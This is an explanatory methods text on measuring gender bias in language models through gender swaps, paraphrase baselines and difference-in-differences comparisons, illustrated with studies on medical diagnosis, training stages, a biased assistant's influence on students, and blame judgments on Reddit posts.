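Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied an early version of the test to sentiment. They compared whole distributions of scores between 0 and 1 rather than averages. For each threshold, they calculated the absolute difference between the shares of texts scoring above it in the two versions. The average of these differences over all thresholds is the Wasserstein-1 distance. In one example, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a friend 1,000 times when the friend was an accountant and 1,000 times when the friend was a baker. The texts about the baker were more positive, and the distance was 0.13.

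The distance can reveal differences that don't appear in the averages. If every text about a man scored 0.5, while half the texts about women scored 0 and half scored 1, the averages would be equal but the distance would be 0.5. The distance doesn't show which gender the model favoured, and with a limited number of texts it will be above zero even for a model that ignores gender.

The two sets of answers also contain different names and pronouns, which can affect the sentiment scorer. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) solved this problem in *FAIRPAIR* by comparing texts about the same person. They had models continue a prompt about John, changed John to Jane in the result, and compared it with the same model's continuation of the prompt about Jane. Any effect of Jane's name and pronouns on the scorer then applies to both texts.

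Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.30 in sentiment, and a converted John text and a Jane text differ by 0.33. The FairPair score is 0.33² / (0.30 × 0.30), or 1.21. A score of 1 would mean that changing the gender made no more difference than repeating the prompt. They found more words about work, finance and technology in the texts that started with John, and more about family, hobbies and kindness in those that started with Jane.

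### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Giving a model the same prompt again provides a useful minimum baseline. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) swapped the gendered words in each of 600 student essays and measured how much the meaning of the models' feedback changed. For comparison, they also had the models respond again to unchanged essays.

In all six models, the feedback changed more when male words became female than when female words became male. Du and colleagues interpret this as gender bias, but the essays with male words may, for example, have contained more words to swap. The distance between two pieces of feedback is the same in either direction, so the asymmetry must come from differences between the two groups of essays or from how well the swaps worked.

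A gender swap also changes a prompt's wording, and models can react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore compared gender swaps with paraphrases. They used 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was medically relevant. They swapped the patient's gender in one copy of each question. In another copy, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reword a sentence, changing about the same share of the text as the swap did. In their other experiments, for example, one paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

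| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (8B) | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, larger version (70B) | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses, but rewording a sentence changed nearly the same number. Without the paraphrases, a reader could wrongly attribute all of those changes to gender. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but there was some evidence that gender had an effect beyond that of rewording.

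A paraphrase used as a baseline has to change about as much of the text as the gender swap does. When Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavily rewritten paragraph would therefore make the swap look harmless.

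They also revisited MedPerturb, an earlier study that concluded that changes to gender and writing style affected medical decisions by models more than decisions by human experts. They tested four kinds of edit, two of them involving gender, on 100 patient descriptions, using three questions, five measures of change and two Llama models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 5 of the 120 tests were significant against the paraphrase baseline. All 5 were for adding colourful language, and none of the 60 gender tests was significant.

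This is only weak evidence that gender had no effect, because 100 descriptions are too few to detect a small one reliably. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, so a gender effect has to be larger to stand out. But the method does detect obvious effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

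Paraphrasing the prompt is a stricter baseline than repeating it. In the larger Llama model, swapping gender changed the answers to two of the three medical questions significantly more than repeating the prompt did, but not significantly more than paraphrasing it did.

A gender effect did remain in a study of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, in which two Qwen models classified each person as one or the other. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. In the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model usually gave one job such a high probability that a shift of this size did not change its answer.

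### Subtracting a paraphrase effect and subtracting a human gap

The paraphrase baseline serves the same purpose as the human baseline. In each case, the analyst measures what to expect without the effect of interest instead of assuming that it is zero:

excess change = change after gender swap − change after paraphrase

DiD = model's gap − human gap

Subtracting the paraphrase effect from the gender-swap effect removes the model's general sensitivity to wording but leaves in any bias it learned from people, whereas subtracting the human gap removes the bias that people share. A model that copied a strong human bias exactly could therefore have a large excess change over the paraphrase baseline and a DiD of zero.

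A DiD also keeps the sign of each gap, while the share of changed answers counts changes in either direction alike. Suppose any rewording moves a sentiment score by 0.10, up or down with equal probability, and making the person a woman adds 0.05. A swap from male to female then changes the score by +0.15 or −0.05. The average size of these changes, ignoring sign, is 0.10, the same as for a paraphrase, so the excess is zero. With the signs kept, the average is +0.05, which is the true effect of gender.

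The similar percentages on MedQA therefore don't rule out that gender pushed some diagnoses consistently in one direction. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with a regression that coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. With equal numbers of both, its coefficient is half the difference between the average change after a swap to female and the average change after a swap to male.

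This also removes any effect of editing that is the same in both directions. If clumsy edits lower every score by 0.02 and being a woman raises it by 0.05, swaps to female change the score by +0.03 and swaps to male by −0.07. Half the difference is 0.05, the effect of gender alone. A paraphrase baseline is therefore less important when the analyst swaps in both directions and keeps the signs of the changes, because the random effects of wording average out over many prompts.

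### Comparing a model with an earlier stage of its training

An analyst can test whether training changed a gap by using an earlier version of the same model as the baseline. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) does this with OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model had only learned to predict text. The developers then trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

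The researchers had all four versions write about workers in 15 occupations. In one experiment, the prompt stated the worker's gender, and each version wrote 2,400 stories. SiEBERT, the scorer that Rickman used on care records, rated the sentences. The table compares each stage with the base model, in standard deviations of the sentiment measure.

| Last stage of training | Change for men | Change for women | DiD |
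|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −1.351 | −0.886 | +0.465 |
| Pairs of answers | −1.470 | −1.114 | +0.356 |
| Checkable tasks | −1.629 | −1.231 | +0.398 |

After each training stage, the stories were less positive than the base model's for both genders, but the drop was smaller for women. The DiD is the coefficient of the interaction between gender and training stage in a regression, and it is significant in all three rows. The base model's gender gap was only 0.04 standard deviations, so the final model's was about 0.44.

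The general drop in sentiment is three to four times as large as the DiD, which would normally make the result sensitive to the choice of scale. But the base model wrote about women and men with almost the same average sentiment. If its scores for the two genders were also distributed similarly, stretching the scale could change the size of the DiD but would probably not reverse its direction.

A bigger concern is that the base model and the later versions had different prompts. The base model can't follow instructions reliably, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue, while they instructed the later versions to write one. If the instruction made stories about men gloomier, the DiD would include that effect. The three later versions had identical prompts, and the DiD changed by only −0.067 between the first and last of them. Most of the shift towards women therefore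 came from either the first stage of training or the change of prompt.

In a second experiment, the model chose each character's gender because the prompt didn't state one. The DiDs for sentiment were negative (−0.284, −0.200 and −0.409), and the first and last were significant. The opposite result may come from a change in which stories had female characters. After the last stage, the odds that the model made a character female were 3.1 times those of the base model. The regression adjusts for occupation and education, but the stories may have differed in other ways. The first experiment is better evidence of how the model responds to gender, because the researchers set the gender.

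A base model can't substitute for human text because it was trained on a mixture of many kinds of writing, and its gender gap may be larger or smaller than the gap in any particular human collection.

### A biased assistant and 123 students

Analysts can also keep the model the same and change its instructions. *Contaminated Collaboration* gave Llama 3.3 a deliberately biased prompt and found a DiD of −0.324 in how far essays presented people as taking charge. The baseline was a "neutral" prompt that told the model to base its career suggestions only on a person's experience and skills. The DiD therefore compares the model's behavior under two instructions, and neither necessarily shows how the model behaves without either instruction.

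The researchers then tested whether the bias carried over to people who used the model. They randomly assigned 123 students to write a career plan for the person in a short biography without AI, with the neutral assistant, or with the biased one. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns, and the students wrote the final text themselves. The table shows the average share of sentences that presented the person as taking charge, with gaps calculated before rounding.

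| Writer | Men | Women | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | −0.117 |
| Students with neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | −0.032 |
| Students with biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | −0.242 |
| Model with neutral prompt | 0.610 | 0.591 | −0.019 |
| Model with biased prompt | 0.631 | 0.288 | −0.343 |

The three student gaps differed significantly (p = 0.014). Students with the biased assistant suggested a job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender 71% of the time, compared with 45% for students without AI. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

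According to the paper, the biased assistant led to a significantly larger gap than in both other groups. The published averages and standard deviations support this for the comparison with the neutral assistant (DiD = −0.210, p < 0.01), but the evidence is weaker for the comparison with students who had no AI (DiD = −0.125, p ≈ 0.09). There is better evidence for a simpler effect, that the biased assistant lowered the average for women compared with students who worked alone (p = 0.037).

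The paper also suggests that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping. The gap was significant for students working alone but not for those with the neutral assistant. However, the DiD between these groups is +0.085, with a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference between them is not significant. A study would need more students to tell whether the neutral assistant helped.

The students who worked without AI also provide a human baseline for the model itself, because both wrote about the same biographies. With the biased prompt, the model's essays favoured men more strongly than the students' did, with a DiD of −0.226. The DiD is −0.324 against the model's own essays under the neutral prompt, which measures how much the biased prompt changed them. The two figures differ by 0.098 because the students' essays favoured men more than the model's neutral essays did.

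### Who gets the blame?

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used gender swaps to study moral judgments. It started with 11,270 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female for the poster and the other person. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

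| Model | Verdicts changed by a swap | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift towards women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 points |

The researchers didn't use a paraphrase baseline, so the percentages of changed verdicts include changes caused by random variation and small differences in wording. But these changes should favour men as often as women. The excess over 50% is therefore good evidence of a gender effect, unless GPT-4o's rewrites also made one gender sound more sympathetic. The net shift is much smaller than the share of changed verdicts, especially for Qwen, because many changes cancelled each other out.

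The other person's gender mattered more than the poster's. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that the model would blame the poster by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. None of the models blamed him when the partner was a man, but three of the four did when the partner was a woman.

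This example also shows a weakness of gender swaps, since changing one partner's gender turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romantic relationships. Making the other person female still multiplied the odds of blame by between 2 and 4 in all four models, and the effect of the poster's gender remained significant in three.

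The forum's users voted only on the original version of each post, so using their verdicts as a human baseline means comparing men and women across different stories. Betti and colleagues found that the raw odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for men, but differences between the stories account for much of that gap.

Using the raw human figure would therefore mislead. When the models judged identical conflicts, the odds of blame were only about 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for male posters as for female ones. Subtracting the human gap would make all four models look less favourable to women than people are.

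The matched human data are a fairer baseline, but an imprecise one. For the pairs that readers rated as similar, the 95% interval for the difference between men and women was −10 to 16 percentage points. Going by the published counts, the poster's gender shifted each model's verdicts by less than 5 points on balance. That is well within the interval, so the human data can't show whether the models are more lenient towards women than people are.

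They also provide no baseline for the models' strongest effect, because Betti and colleagues studied only the poster's gender. Betti and colleagues do cite experiments in which people read short invented stories and judged women more mildly than men. A similar experiment could test all four versions of each Reddit post, showing each person only one. Subtracting the gender swap's effect on people's verdicts from its effect on the model's verdicts would then compare how people and the model respond to the same conflicts.

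### Choosing a baseline for the question

The right baseline depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | Comparison | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model sensitive to gender? | Female and male versions of the same prompt, with paraphrases to measure sensitivity to wording | Whether people respond in the same way |
| Did training change its response to gender? | The gap before and after training, with the same prompts | Whether the earlier gap was fair |
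| Did an instruction change it? | The gap with and without the instruction | Whether other instructions would have the same effect |
| Does it differ from people? | The model's gap and the gap in human text on the same subjects | Whether people are fair |

These questions can have different answers for the same model. Suppose a model's gap on gender-swapped prompts is +0.06 both before and after its later training, and people given the same prompts also have a gap of +0.06. The model is sensitive to gender, but training didn't change this, and the model doesn't differ from people. If training had reduced the gap to zero, the model would no longer be sensitive to gender on average, and its DiD would be −0.06 against both the earlier version and people.

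The best way to compare a model with people would be to give gender-swapped prompts to both. This would remove differences in events from both gaps and still show whether the model's response to gender differs from people's. Human writers might guess the purpose if they saw both versions of a prompt, so each should receive only one, chosen at random, as in the student experiment. Such a study would cost more than collecting existing articles, but even a small one could show how much of the gap in a larger collection of human text comes from the events it describes.
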